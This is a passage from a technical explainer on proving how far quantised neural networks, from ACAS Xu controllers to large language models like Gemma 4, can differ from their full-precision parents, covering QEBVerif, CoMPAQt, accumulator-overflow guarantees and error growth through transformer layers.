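The first term is the difference from the previous layer, multiplied by the quantised weight. The second is the weight's rounding error, multiplied by the parent's value. QEBVerif adds both terms over all the inputs to a neuron, includes the bias error, and allows half a step for rounding the result. Both terms are usually small, so the range stays much narrower than one obtained by subtracting two large outputs.

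Zhang and colleagues' example, introduced earlier, has this parent network:

- h₁ = ReLU(1.2x₁ − 0.2x₂)
- h₂ = ReLU(−0.7x₁ + 0.8x₂)
- y = 0.3h₁ + 0.7h₂

The quantised version rounds the weights, h₁ and h₂ to multiples of 0.25, so the weight 1.2 becomes 1.25 and −0.2 becomes −0.25. The inputs are integers from 0 to 15, which the parent divides by 15 and the quantised version by 16, so their scaled inputs differ slightly.

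For the input (9, 6), the parent receives 0.6 and 0.4 and computes h₁ = 0.64 and h₂ = 0, which gives y = 0.192. The quantised version receives 0.5625 and 0.375, computes 0.609 for h₁, rounds this to 0.5 and outputs y = 0.125. The two outputs differ by 0.067, the largest difference among the nine inputs within one step of (9, 6). If the developer rounded only the weights, the largest difference would be 0.044.

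Now let each input vary by up to three steps, so that x₁ runs from 6 to 12 and x₂ from 3 to 9. QEBVerif's interval method bounds the difference in h₁ by adding three ranges:

- The difference in the inputs contributes between −0.059 and −0.022.
- Rounding the weights contributes between −0.010 and 0.030.
- Rounding h₁ contributes between −0.125 and 0.125.

The total runs from −0.194 to 0.133. The same calculation for h₂ gives −0.204 to 0.123. QEBVerif can raise the lower end to −0.2, because the parent's h₂ never exceeds 0.2 and the quantised h₂ is never negative. Carrying both ranges through the last layer gives an output difference between −0.245 and 0.118. Subtracting the two networks' output ranges would have given a wider range, from −0.264 to 0.330.

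The maximum true error in this larger box is 0.152, at (6, 8), where the parent has h₂ = 0.147 but the quantised version rounds it down to 0.

QEBVerif also has a symbolic method, which keeps x₁ and x₂ in the formulas for as long as possible. In terms of the parent's inputs, the quantised h₁ is about 1.172x₁ − 0.234x₂ before rounding. Subtracting the parent's 1.2x₁ − 0.2x₂ leaves −0.028x₁ − 0.034x₂, so most of each term cancels. With the rounding of h₁ included, the difference ranges from −0.168 to 0.107, which is tighter than the interval method's range.

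At the output, the symbolic method bounds the difference between −0.197 and 0.205. This is tighter than the interval method's range at the lower end and looser at the upper end. Both ranges are sound, so the true difference must lie where they overlap, between −0.197 and 0.118. Combining the two methods therefore proves that the error is below 0.2, which neither method proves alone.

### How the proofs fare as the box and the network grow

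Zhang and colleagues tested the methods on four quantised versions of one ACAS Xu network. Five inputs and five error limits between 0.05 and 0.4 gave 25 tasks for each box size. Input values have 8 bits, so a box of radius 3 allows each input value to move by about 1.2% of its full range in either direction, and a radius of 26 allows about 10%.

For the 8-bit version, the symbolic method proved 24 of the 25 tasks at radius 3, 18 at radius 6, eight at radius 13 and only five at radii 19 and 26. The range it could prove for the output difference widened from an average of 0.16 at radius 6 to about 210 at radius 26. These figures measure how well the method works, and the quantised network may have met many of the limits that the method failed to prove.

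More bits generally helped. With 10 bits, the symbolic method proved all 25 tasks at radius 3. With 4 bits it proved none, while subtracting the two output ranges proved 15. The symbolic method adds a rounding allowance at every layer. With 4 bits these allowances are large, and later layers magnify them. Computing the two ranges separately helps because clamping limits how large the quantised network's values can get.

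A proof at radius 3 covers very little of the airspace. Each box contains seven of the 256 possible values for each input, so covering every combination for one network would take about 69 million boxes. At the measured 1.1 seconds per box, checking them one after another would take nearly two and a half years. At radius 26, about 3,000 boxes would be enough, but the method fails on most of the tasks.

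For boxes this small, running both networks on every input may be quicker than proving how far they differ. A radius-3 box contains 7⁵ = 16,807 inputs. Running both networks on all of them takes roughly 440 million multiplications, which an ordinary processor can finish in less than a second. QEBVerif's guarantee also covers only these inputs. It doesn't include the error from rounding a sensor reading to 8 bits, so engineers would have to add that separately.

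Zhang and colleagues also tried 16 larger boxes taken from safety properties that other researchers had written for ACAS Xu. An aviation engineer would care about these boxes most, because each comes with a requirement on what the network should advise there. They tested each box with five error limits and four bit widths, which made 320 tasks, and layer-by-layer analysis proved two of them.

It is impossible to test every image. If each of the 784 pixels can take seven values, there are 7⁷⁸⁴ images in the box, a number with more than 600 digits. Zhang and colleagues trained five MNIST classifiers and chose 30 images for each, with error limits of 1, 2, 4, 6 and 8, making 150 tasks. The table shows how many tasks the symbolic method proved for the 8-bit versions when every pixel could change by up to 3, 6 or 10 brightness levels.

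| Hidden layers | Parameters | 3 levels | 6 levels | 10 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 100 neurons | 79,500 | 136 | 105 | 71 |
| 2 of 100 neurons | 89,600 | 108 | 63 | 0 |
| 3 of 100 neurons | 99,700 | 86 | 14 | 0 |
| 2 of 512 neurons | 669,700 | 128 | 60 | 3 |
| 4 of 1,024 neurons | 3.96 million | 27 | 0 | 0 |

The number of layers seems to matter more than the number of parameters. The network with two layers of 512 neurons has nearly seven times as many parameters as the one with three layers of 100, yet the method proved more tasks for it at every radius. Each layer multiplies the uncertainty from the one before, as with the deep controllers that Aster failed on. Depth isn't the only factor, since the wider two-layer network did better than the narrower one at 3 levels.

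The error limits are also loose. Under the margin rule, an error bound of 1 on every score guarantees that an answer stays the same only if its lead is more than 2, and a bound of 8 requires a lead of more than 16. Engineers would also have to bound the nine scores that QEBVerif leaves out.

### What an exact solver can recover

When the layer-by-layer analysis fails, QEBVerif uses a slower, complete method. It gives a solver a mixed-integer linear programme, the type of problem Aster solves to choose word lengths. Yes/no variables in the programme record choices such as whether a ReLU passes its input on or outputs 0. The result is either a proof or a counterexample.

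QEBVerif passes the range proved for each hidden neuron's difference in the layer-by-layer analysis to the solver as an extra constraint. These constraints rule out many combinations before the search begins.

Zhang and colleagues gave the solver up to an hour per task and as many as 24 processor threads. They left out the largest MNIST network and the two largest ACAS Xu radii to save time. On the remaining 2,700 tasks, the results were:

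- Layer-by-layer analysis alone proved 60%.
- Adding the solver raised the share that QEBVerif settled, by a proof or a counterexample, to 86%.
- Adding the constraints on hidden neurons raised it to 89%.

The constraints made a large difference for some networks. For the 8-bit classifier with two layers of 512 neurons, the fast analysis proved 128 of 150 tasks in about 22 seconds each. QEBVerif settled 130 with the solver, averaging 39 minutes each, and 145 when the extra constraints were added, averaging seven minutes. The constraints slowed the solver down on some other tasks, and Zhang and colleagues don't know exactly why.

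Zhang and colleagues also ran the solver on six of the smaller boxes taken from ACAS Xu safety properties. Without the extra constraints, QEBVerif settled 76 of 120 tasks. The effect of word length varied from box to box. In one box, QEBVerif settled all five tasks for the 4-bit version but none for the 8-bit or 10-bit versions within the hour.

They used the exact results to check whether a larger quantisation error goes with weaker robustness. For the MNIST classifier with one hidden layer, they compared the 4-bit and 8-bit versions on 30 images at three radii. The 8-bit version had smaller errors and was robust in more cases. As the radius grew, its errors barely increased, while the 4-bit version's errors rose sharply and it became less robust.

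Zhang and colleagues suggest that engineers could use the error bound to choose a word length. This is a sensible rule of thumb, but the evidence comes from one network at two word lengths. Giacobbe and colleagues' finding means engineers still have to check the robustness of the version they choose.

### Checking for agreement at run time

QEBVerif's guarantee applies near one chosen input, and engineers have to obtain it before the network ships. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen aimed to guarantee the parent's answer for every input. Their system, CoMPAQt, does most of the proof in advance, and the device does a quick check each time it runs the network.

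The check uses the quantised network's *lead*, which is its highest score minus the next-highest. For each class, CoMPAQt calculates a bound d in advance, which is the largest lead the quantised network ever gives that class on an input where the parent outputs a different one. If the device later measures a lead greater than d, the parent must output the same class. Otherwise the two outputs may differ, and the device has to do more work.

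The check suits a small device because it needs only scores the quantised network has already computed. It is also less demanding than the margin rule. If quantisation changes each score by at most ε, d is at most 2ε, and it may be much smaller because the margin rule's worst case may never happen on any real input.

The toy classifier from the introduction, with the weight of 0.9, illustrates the check. Its 4-bit version gives the wrong class a lead of 0.057 when the input is 0.7. None of the remaining inputs on which the two versions disagree gives a larger lead, so d = 0.057 for that class. When the input is 0.8, the lead is 0.123, which exceeds d, so the device can accept the answer without running the parent. When the input is 0.7, the lead only equals d, so the device runs the parent.

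### How CoMPAQt calculates the bound

Larger networks need a solver, and the calculation is harder than QEBVerif's because the box contains every possible input. Rounding turns each neuron's output into a step function, with up to 256 steps for an 8-bit neuron. Describing this exactly takes one yes/no variable per bit and two more for clamping, or ten for each 8-bit neuron. The number of combinations of these variables could reach 2¹⁰ for one neuron and 2¹⁰⁰⁰ for 100 neurons.

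Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen replace the staircase with the band between two parallel lines, half a step above it and half a step below. Every point of the staircase lies inside the band, so the search covers every possible disagreement, though it may also include some that can't happen. Each neuron then needs at most two yes/no variables.

CoMPAQt also gives the solver limits on how far each neuron in the quantised network can be from the same neuron in the parent. In the toy classifier, the first neuron's quantised value is at most 0.07 below the parent's and at most 0.11 above it. CoMPAQt computes these limits by following the difference through the layers, much as QEBVerif does, and tightens them with short runs of the solver.

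If the solver hasn't finished after an hour and a half, it stops and reports the best upper limit on d that it has proved. This limit is still safe to use, but the higher it is, the more answers need a second opinion. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen illustrate this with a classifier that has two inputs and two classes, whose exact limits are 7.3 and 10.3. Raising them to 15 and 45 would put nearly half of all possible inputs below the limit, although the two versions agree on most of those inputs.

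Adding bits makes the bound smaller. One network, with two hidden layers of 50 neurons, predicts from 14 facts about a person whether their income exceeds $50,000. CoMPAQt's bound for it was 1.47 with 8 bits, 0.11 with 12 and 0.007 with 16. Each four extra bits make the rounding steps 16 times finer, and the bound shrank by roughly the same factor each time.

### Falling back to higher precision

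For the second opinion, the device can keep several versions of the network with different word lengths. It starts with the shortest and moves to longer ones until the lead exceeds the bound for the version it is running. If no version passes, it runs the floating-point parent.

Suppose the bounds for a class are 10 with 8 bits, 5 with 12 bits and 1 with 16 bits. The 8-bit network outputs that class with a lead of 2, which is below 10, so the device can't accept the answer. It skips the 12-bit network, because a lead of about 2 would also be below the bound of 5, and runs the 16-bit network. If the lead there is above 1, the device accepts the 16-bit network's answer.

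Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen proved that this procedure always returns the parent's choice. In their experiments, it took on average 3.8 times less computation than running the parent. The uncorrected quantised networks took 1.4 times less computation than the procedure, but their choices differed from the parent's on some test inputs.

The figure of 3.8 is estimated from word lengths, not measured in time or energy. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen assume that the computation needed for a multiplication grows with the square of the number of bits. An 8-bit network then uses 64 units of computation, and the parent uses 576 because a 32-bit floating-point number has 24 significant binary digits. An average reduction of 3.8 times means about 152 units per input. A device with only an 8-bit network and the parent would reach that average if it also needed the parent for about 15% of inputs.

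The saving is also an average, but a controller has to meet its deadline every time. An input that goes from the 8-bit network straight to the parent uses 640 units, 11% more than running the parent alone. If the device tries 8, 12 and 16 bits first, the total is 1,040 units. An aircraft computer would need enough speed for that worst case, so the method could save energy without allowing a slower processor. It doesn't save memory either, because the device has to store the parent as well as the quantised versions.

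Where the device has room for the parent, this is the strongest form of inheritance discussed so far. Engineers don't need to know how much margin the parent's evaluation left, because the corrected system makes the same choice as the parent on every input in the box. The results of every simulated encounter and every test that depends only on the network's choice carry over, as do the parent's mistakes. However, the proof treats the parent's arithmetic as exact, so rounding inside the real parent could still change the choice when its two best scores are almost equal.

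Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen tested this on ACAS Xu by comparing the flight paths that follow from each network's advice. With the corrections, the paths matched the parent's, but without them the quantised versions' paths deviated by as much as 65.83 miles. Because each turn changes the network's next inputs, a quantised version can agree with its parent on most separate test inputs and still produce a very different path.

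### A cheaper version with a weaker guarantee

For devices with no room for the parent, Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen propose training several networks for the same task from different random starting points and quantising them to a short word length. The device tries each in turn and accepts the first answer whose lead exceeds that network's bound. If no answer passes, it returns the original quantised network's answer with a warning that the parent's answer might differ.

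This version agreed with the parent on 99.994% of test inputs and was 4.1 times more efficient. But when the device accepts an answer from the second network, CoMPAQt has proved only that the second network's own parent would give the same answer. The developers ran their safety evaluations on the first parent, which may disagree with the second because the two started from different random numbers and learned different weights. To rely on this version, the developers would have to evaluate the whole collection of networks, which removes much of the benefit of carrying results over.

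The warning may be the more useful part. A device running only the original quantised network could still compare each lead with the bound, and alert a pilot or switch to a simpler backup system whenever the parent might give a different answer. Engineers could then carry the parent's results over for the answers that pass this check and deal with the rest separately.

### The size of network these methods can handle

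CoMPAQt's classifiers for images and tables of personal data have either two hidden layers or two convolutional layers (which apply one small set of weights across the whole image) followed by an ordinary layer. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen point out that networks of this size are typical of research that proves properties for every possible input. QEBVerif handled a network with almost four million parameters, but only for images within 3 brightness levels of a chosen image. It proved 27 of 150 tasks, at nearly five minutes each.

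Both tools are also built for networks whose layers pass data straight forward and whose only non-linear function is ReLU, because ReLU consists of two straight lines that a solver can describe with a single yes/no variable. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen expect to be able to add some other kinds of layer, and Zhang and colleagues leave other non-linear functions to future work. In the 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model that NVIDIA quantised, many steps multiply one activation by another. The model also has about 6,500 times as many parameters as QEBVerif's largest network.

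## Large language models: bounding overflow and bounding output error

Gemma 4, like most large language models, is a *transformer*. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues, 2025) gives a compact definition. A table turns each token of the prompt into a vector, which in a mid-sized model is a list of about 4,096 numbers, and a stack of layers then updates the vectors. Each layer has two blocks. The *attention* block multiplies pairs of tokens' activations to get a score for each pair, uses a formula called *softmax* to convert the scores into weights that add up to 1, and uses the weights to average information from the other tokens. The other block passes each vector through two weight matrices with a non-linear function between them. The model adds each block's output to the block's input, which is called a *residual connection*. Most models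 also *normalise* the vectors, rescaling them to a standard size before each block, but Meyer and colleagues leave this out for simplicity. A final matrix turns the last vector into a score for every possible next token, and softmax converts these scores into probabilities.

Certifying a quantised transformer requires ruling out overflow and bounding the error in its final scores. Engineers can already rule out overflow in the transformer's integer sums for any prompt, but the error bounds obtained so far are too large to show that a safety result still holds after quantisation.

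### Keeping integer sums within the accumulator

Engineers call the register that holds the running total of a layer's products an *accumulator*. If no input exceeds x_max in size, the running total can never exceed x_max times the sum of the weights' absolute values. A signed accumulator with P bits holds values up to 2^(P−1) − 1, so overflow is impossible if

(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_K|) × x_max ≤ 2^(P−1) − 1

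Colbert, Pappalardo and Petri-Koenig (2023), in *A2Q*, derive this rule and build a training method on it.

A designer who knows only the number formats has to assume that every weight is as large as its format allows. An unsigned 8-bit input is at most 255 and a signed 8-bit weight is at most 128 in size, so each product is at most 32,640. A 32-bit accumulator holds up to 2,147,483,647, enough for 65,793 such products. Colbert, Franco and colleagues note in *Accumulator-Aware Post-Training Quantization for Large Language Models* (2024) that sums in billion-parameter language models often have more than ten thousand terms. A 32-bit accumulator is usually large enough for these sums.

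Some processors run twice as fast with 16-bit accumulators, but those accumulators can only hold values up to 32,767. With 8-bit unsigned inputs, the absolute values of the weights can then add up to at most 128. Each non-zero integer weight has an absolute value of at least 1, so at most 128 weights in a sum of 4,096 terms can be non-zero, and about 97% must be zero.

The rule covers every partial sum in any order. Unlike Aster's proof, it therefore works on processors that saturate as well as on those that wrap round. It also prevents saturation from making the result depend on the order of the additions.

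A2Q enforces the rule during training. It stores each neuron's weights as a direction and a total size, caps the size at the limit, and rounds every weight towards zero so that rounding can't push the total back over the limit. Colbert and colleagues tested it on four image networks, and most lost less than 1% of their performance with 16-bit accumulators. *Quantized Neural Networks for Low-Precision Accumulation with Guaranteed Overflow Avoidance* (Colbert, Pappalardo and Petri-Koenig, 2023), an earlier version of the work, reports that with 8-bit weights and activations the constraint reduced 98.2% of the weights to zero on average, yet the networks kept 99.2% of their floating-point performance.

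*A2Q+* (Colbert, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2024) loosened the limit by making each neuron's weights add up to zero. The worst input for such a neuron is 255 wherever the weight is positive and 0 wherever it is negative, or the reverse, so only half of the weights' total absolute value counts at once. This raises the limit for a 16-bit accumulator from 128 to 256. With this change, the image classifier ResNet50 kept 95% of its accuracy with 12-bit accumulators.

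### Extending the rule to language models

Retraining a large language model to satisfy the rule takes a lot of compute, and A2Q works poorly on finished models because rounding every weight towards zero introduces too much error. Colbert, Franco and colleagues' method, AXE, adds the rule to existing post-training methods such as GPTQ. It tracks how much of the permitted total the earlier weights have used and clips the next weight to what is left. GPTQ then adjusts the later weights to compensate for both the clipping and the rounding.

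AXE also divides long sums into groups of 128 terms, each with its own 16-bit accumulator and its own allowance. A wider accumulator adds up the group totals. For 4,096 terms it needs 16 + 12 − 7 = 21 bits, because 2¹² terms in groups of 2⁷ make 2⁵ groups. Without the grouping, the same small allowance would have to cover more weights in wider models.

The table gives the perplexity of several models with 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

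| Model | 16-bit floating point | Quantised, 32-bit accumulators | Quantised, 16-bit accumulators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 70 million parameters | 41.1 | 56.8 | 76.4 |
| Pythia, 1 billion | 11.7 | 12.3 | 12.7 |
| Pythia, 12 billion | 7.7 | 7.9 | 8.0 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 6.5 | 6.9 | 7.1 |

For the larger models, guaranteeing no overflow in 16 bits raises perplexity very little. According to the abstract, Llama 3 8B keeps up to 98% of its floating-point perplexity, but these figures give 92%. A number near 98% better fits a comparison between the two quantised versions.

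Without such a guarantee, software libraries rely on testing. Colbert and colleagues report that FBGEMM, XNNPACK and Ryzen AI typically turn off 16-bit accumulation if overflows occur too often during tests. As with the digital filter, a test can miss an input that causes overflow.

AXE's guarantee doesn't depend on a declared set of prompts, because the quantiser clamps every integer input to between 0 and 255 whatever the user types, and the proof needs nothing else. But the guarantee doesn't limit how much the quantised model can differ from its parent. Pythia 70M's perplexity nearly doubled after quantisation, even though it has the same guarantee as the larger models.

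Attention needs separate treatment because both factors in its products are activations and the number of terms can equal the number of tokens. A prompt of 100,000 tokens exceeds the limit of 65,793 terms, but the sum of the products still fits easily in 32 bits. The attention weights add up to 1, and rounding them to the nearest multiple of 1/255 can at most double that total, so the integers that represent them add up to no more than 510 however long the prompt is.

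Many quantised models keep their activations in 16-bit floating point, where the integer rule doesn't apply. The standard 16-bit format has a maximum value of 65,504. *Demystifying Numerical Instability in LLM Inference* (2026) warns that one activation beyond that limit can turn the whole calculation into invalid values, though it describes such cases as very infrequent. BF16 avoids the problem because it has a much wider range.

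Engineers could try to rule out this overflow too, starting from the normalisation step. A vector of 4,096 entries rescaled to a root mean square (RMS) of 1 has no entry larger than 64, the square root of 4,096. They can then use that limit and the known weights to bound the sums that follow. The resulting ranges would hold for every prompt, but some might be wider than the format can represent, even if no real prompt produced values too large for it.

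### How an error grows through the layers

Suppose the quantised model's activations differ from the parent's by at most e_(k−1) when they enter layer k. The layer can magnify that difference by at most its *gain* g_k, and its own rounding adds at most r_k. The difference on the way out is therefore at most

e_k = g_k × e_(k−1) + r_k

The digital filter with the coefficient 0.9 followed the same recursion, with time steps in place of layers, and its error never exceeded ten times a single rounding error. In a transformer, the gain can be greater than 1. The table starts with an error of 2⁻⁸ (about 0.004) and adds the same amount at each of 32 layers.

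| Gain of each layer | Error bound after 32 layers |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0.13 |
| 1.1 | 0.87 |
| 2 | 34 million |

With a gain of 2, the initial error alone grows from 2⁻⁸ to 2²⁴, or about 17 million, and the layers' own errors double it. Each extra fractional bit halves the bound, so reducing it to 0.001 would take about 35 more bits in every value, which is more than the whole word length of most quantised models.

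A gain of 2 is a reasonable assumption. Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) point out in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* that a residual connection can double a difference even if the block inside it has a gain of only 1, because the difference passes both through the block and around it. A transformer layer has two such connections, so its gain could be 4.

Real errors are far smaller than the worst-case bound. Suppose rounding changes each of a neuron's 4,096 weights by about 0.003, and the input is a normalised vector. If the rounding errors are unrelated to the input, they partly cancel, and the sum is typically off by about 0.2. The worst case is about 12, which is 64 times as large, but it requires every input to be large where the weight error is large and to have a matching sign. The full recursion would be accurate only if something similar happened at every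 layer, and the error entering each layer also lay in the direction that layer amplifies most.

Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, ran TinyLlama, a 22-layer model, in BF16 and in the standard 16-bit format, and the final scores typically differed by about 0.026. Rounding a number between 1 and 2 to BF16 can introduce an error of up to 2⁻⁸, and a gain of 2 at each of 22 layers would turn that into 16,384. So the recursion can overstate the typical error by a factor of hundreds of thousands. Even the small real error made 59 of 100 answers to maths questions diverge, mostly from a point where two tokens were almost tied.

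These errors stay small because they cancel, and that cancellation depends on the prompts. A certificate has to hold for the prompts an attacker would choose, and Du and colleagues' measurements can't rule out a prompt that makes the errors add up instead of cancelling.

### Attention, normalisation and outliers

An attention block has no fixed gain, because larger activations make it more sensitive. Suppose a token gives equal weight to two others whose values are 100 and −100. Their average is 0. Each score is the first token's *query* multiplied by another token's *key*. If the keys are 100 and 0, an error of 0.001 in the query raises the first score by 0.1. The weights become 0.525 and 0.475, and the average moves from 0 to 5, so attention magnifies the error 5,000 times. If the keys were 10 and 0 and the values 10 and −10, it would magnify the same error only 50 times.

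Meyer and colleagues cite a proof that this has no limit unless the inputs have one. If no token's vector is longer than r and the prompt has n tokens, the gain of a single attention unit is at most

√3 × V × √(A² r⁴ (4n + 1) + n)

where V is the most that the matrix producing the values can stretch a vector, and A is the same figure for the combined query and key matrices. Meyer and colleagues give 30 as roughly the greatest vector length in BERT-base, an older language model. With V and A both equal to 1 and a prompt of 1,000 tokens, the formula gives a gain of about 99,000 for one attention unit. The growth with the square root of the prompt's length isn't just a weakness of the proof, because for moderate lengths there are inputs that cause it.

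Normalisation limits the size of the vectors that reach attention, so the gain is at least finite. But normalisation can also magnify errors. Rescaling a vector from an RMS of 50 to 1 divides its error by 50, but rescaling one from an RMS of 0.01 to 1 multiplies its error by 100, so a proof has to cover the smallest vector that could occur. Programs usually add a small constant to avoid dividing by zero. If that constant is 0.00001, added to the mean square before taking the root, normalisation's gain can reach 316. Newhouse and colleagues note that the published code for LipsFormer, an earlier low-sensitivity transformer, sets a constant of this kind to zero in its attention blocks, which may make any bound impossible.

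Normalisation before the final matrix also limits the output error. A vector of 4,096 entries with an RMS of 1 has a length of 64. If each row of the final matrix has a length of 1, every score lies between −64 and 64, so the parent's and the quantised model's scores can differ by at most 128. This bound holds for every prompt and is far below 34 million. But it protects no choices under the margin rule, which would require a lead above 256, because no lead can exceed 128.

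Outlier activations add to the error at each layer. If the largest activation is 1,000 and all activations share one signed 8-bit scale, the grid has steps of about 8, so rounding can shift any other value by up to about 4. According to *Demystifying Numerical Instability in LLM Inference*, the extreme values typically occur in the same 0.1% to 1% of positions in the activation vector, so developers know where to expect them.

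One remedy is to rotate the vector before quantising it. A rotation can turn (8, 0, 0, 0) into (4, 4, 4, 4), which needs a grid only half as wide, and the developer reverses the rotation in the weights so that the exact result doesn't change. In Colbert and colleagues' tests with 16-bit accumulators, rotation reduced the perplexity of Llama 3 8B from 37.9 to 7.1. It reduces the rounding error that enters attention, but it doesn't shorten the vector, so the worst-case gain stays as high as before.

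### Transformers trained to be less sensitive

A network has a *Lipschitz bound* of K if changing its input by some amount never changes its output by more than K times that amount. Newhouse and colleagues trained transformers with such a bound built in. After every training step, they limited how far each weight matrix could stretch a vector. They also removed normalisation and scaled down the attention scores.

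In a network with N residual connections, they replaced each one, x + block(x), with the weighted average

((N − 1)/N) × x + (1/N) × block(x)

If the block has a gain of 1, so does the average, and the error no longer doubles. This works only while the activations stay small, and Newhouse and colleagues couldn't get good performance without letting them grow.

They tested the method on a transformer with 145 million parameters, tiny by 2026 standards. Accuracy here is the share of tokens in unseen internet text that the model predicts correctly.

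| Lipschitz bound | Tokens used in training | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.7 billion | 21.2% |
| 10¹¹⁰ | 0.7 billion | 36.5% |
| 10²⁶⁴ | 2.8 billion | 39.5% |
| None (the baseline) | 0.7 billion | 39.4% |

To match the baseline, Newhouse and colleagues had to accept a bound of 10²⁶⁴ and train on four times as much text. With that bound, an engineer would need about 877 fractional bits in the input just to guarantee an output error below 1.

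An accurate transformer need not magnify errors 10²⁶⁴ times, because Newhouse and colleagues reach that figure by multiplying and adding worst cases block by block, and they acknowledge that tighter methods exist. In a batch of 393,000 tokens, the model's largest activation was 160, which suggests that it operates far from the worst case. The baseline's largest was 148,480, which would overflow the standard 16-bit format. Training for low sensitivity may therefore make a model easier to quantise even when the formal bound is too loose to be useful.

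A bound of 10 isn't necessarily small enough either. Newhouse and colleagues measure changes by their RMS over a vector's entries. If the input changes by 0.001 on this measure, the scores change by at most 0.01. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the whole change could fall on one score and move it by 2.2. The bound also has to be judged against the margins between scores. Dividing all of a model's scores by 10 reduces a bound of 10 to 1, but it also divides every margin by 10, so the decisions are no safer.

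### From input sensitivity to quantisation error

A Lipschitz bound of this kind limits how much the output can change when the input changes, but quantisation changes the weights. The bound is still relevant because an error in one layer's weights changes that layer's output, which is the input to later layers. Newhouse and colleagues note that, for any network split into two parts, the effect of changing the first part's weights depends on how sensitive the second part is to its inputs.

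Applying this to each layer in turn gives the recursion again. With three layers, the final error is at most

g₃g₂r₁ + g₃r₂ + r₃

if both models receive exactly the same input. Here r₁ is the error that quantisation causes in the first layer, and the next two layers can magnify it. An engineer needs the gain of every group of final layers, and a single bound for the whole network doesn't provide that. For example, a first layer with a gain of 0.001 followed by a second with a gain of 10,000 gives an overall bound of 10, but an error that starts in the first layer's output can still grow 10,000 times.

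Newhouse and colleagues aimed to keep the sensitivity small at every layer, which makes their design more suitable. They multiplied matrices in 8-bit floating point, but they didn't compare a quantised copy with its parent. Someone would still have to calculate the error each layer adds before their bound of 10 could be used in a certificate.

### Prompts as an input box

A prompt is a sequence of whole numbers, each standing for a token in the vocabulary. Both versions of the model receive the same numbers, so there is no sensor error to allow for. Meyer and colleagues point out that a transformer's actual input space is finite and therefore bounded. Coverage, which failed on Ariane 5, is easy to achieve for text because a proof for every sequence up to the model's maximum length covers every prompt, including the partial answers that the model adds to its own input.

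But there are too many prompts to check one by one. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ prompts of 1,000 tokens. Range analysis would instead enclose the tokens' vectors in a box. If each vector has 4,096 numbers, the box has 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ corners, but only 50,000 points in it correspond to tokens. A proof for the box has to hold at every point in it, so it may fail because of an input that no prompt can produce.

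A smaller box is less useful for prompts than for images. A bound that QEBVerif proves near one photograph covers many slightly different photographs. A small box around one prompt's vectors may contain no other prompt, because changing even one token substitutes a different vector, which can lie outside the box. The proof would then cover only that one prompt, which the developer could run on both models instead.

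Computing scales at run time makes the error harder to bound, because the step size then depends on the prompt. For a normalised vector of 4,096 entries, the largest entry might ordinarily be 5, giving 8-bit steps of 0.04 and rounding errors of up to 0.02. A simple range analysis has to assume that the largest entry could be 64 and allow an error of 0.25 in every entry, even though all the other entries would then be 0 and need no rounding. This is the dependency problem again, and a more careful analysis could avoid some of it.

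### Could better methods close the gap?

The bounds above come from crude methods, and better ones exist for some parts of the problem. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) describes the usual approach to transformers, in which the verifier encloses each non-linear step between linear bounds and carries these through to the output. This preserves some of the dependence between activations that interval arithmetic discards.

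Softmax is one place where this loses precision. Suppose attention averages three values, 0, 5 and 10, and each token's score can lie anywhere between −0.5 and 0.5. Each attention weight can then range from 0.16 to 0.58. A verifier that treats the weights as independent computes a lower bound of 2.3 for the average, but the weights that produce 2.3 don't add up to 1. *Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Davoodi, 2026) solves part of this problem exactly.

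The true minimum always occurs when the smallest values have the highest possible scores and the rest have the lowest. There are four ways to divide three values this way, and trying all four gives 3.2. For K values there are K + 1 ways, so the method remains fast for long sequences.

Rezazadeh and Davoodi tested this on small attention networks that distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. With images divided into 16 patches and each pixel allowed to vary by 0.03, the share of correctly classified images that they could prove robust rose from 20.3% to 77.8%. With all ten digits, it rose only from 0.1% to 1.2%. They also proved that no method that uses only a separate interval for each score can do better, so further progress requires tracking how the scores depend on each other and on the values.

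As of May 2026, these experiments had used image models with a single attention block and no layer normalisation. They bounded one model's response to altered inputs, not the difference between two versions of a model. A tool could track that difference from layer to layer, as QEBVerif does, but it would have to do so through 32 or more blocks instead of one. Rezazadeh and Davoodi note that guarantees for large language models are of other kinds. Some cover a filter placed around the model, some cover a stated distribution of prompts, and some cover the actions a monitor permits. A guarantee for a distribution of prompts could support a claim about average behaviour, but it doesn't protect against an attacker who chooses prompts outside that distribution.

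Another approach is to start from the algorithm that quantises the model. GPTQ and similar methods choose each layer's new weights to minimise the error in its output on a small calibration set. *Quantization Error Propagation*, by Arai and Ichikawa, describes these methods and reports that accuracy falls significantly at 2 or 3 bits. For inputs outside the calibration set, an engineer can still bound a single layer's error, because the difference between its old and new weights is known, but a bound for the whole model again depends on the layers' gains. As of 2026, AXE's protection against overflow therefore applies to models with billions of parameters, but there is no comparably useful worst-case bound on their output error.

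Training a less sensitive parent would reduce the gains themselves. Newhouse and colleagues had better results on a small scale. Their three-layer transformer, with about two million parameters and a Lipschitz bound below 2, predicted Shakespeare's text with 60% accuracy. It had a lower prediction loss than a larger published model without a bound, though that model may not have been well tuned. They suggest that progress at larger scales may need a different architecture or something better than a single bound for all inputs. The developer has to choose a low-sensitivity design before training the parent, so this approach can't provide a certificate for models already in use, such as Gemma 4.

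## When the arithmetic that runs differs from the arithmetic analysed

The calculations so far have treated the floating-point parent as a single function, P. But one set of weights gives many slightly different functions, because computers don't all add the same numbers in the same order or with the same precision. Engineers who want to prove how far a quantised model differs from its parent have to specify which of these functions they are comparing it with. They have to do the same for the quantised model if any part of it runs in floating point.

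### Why floating-point sums depend on order

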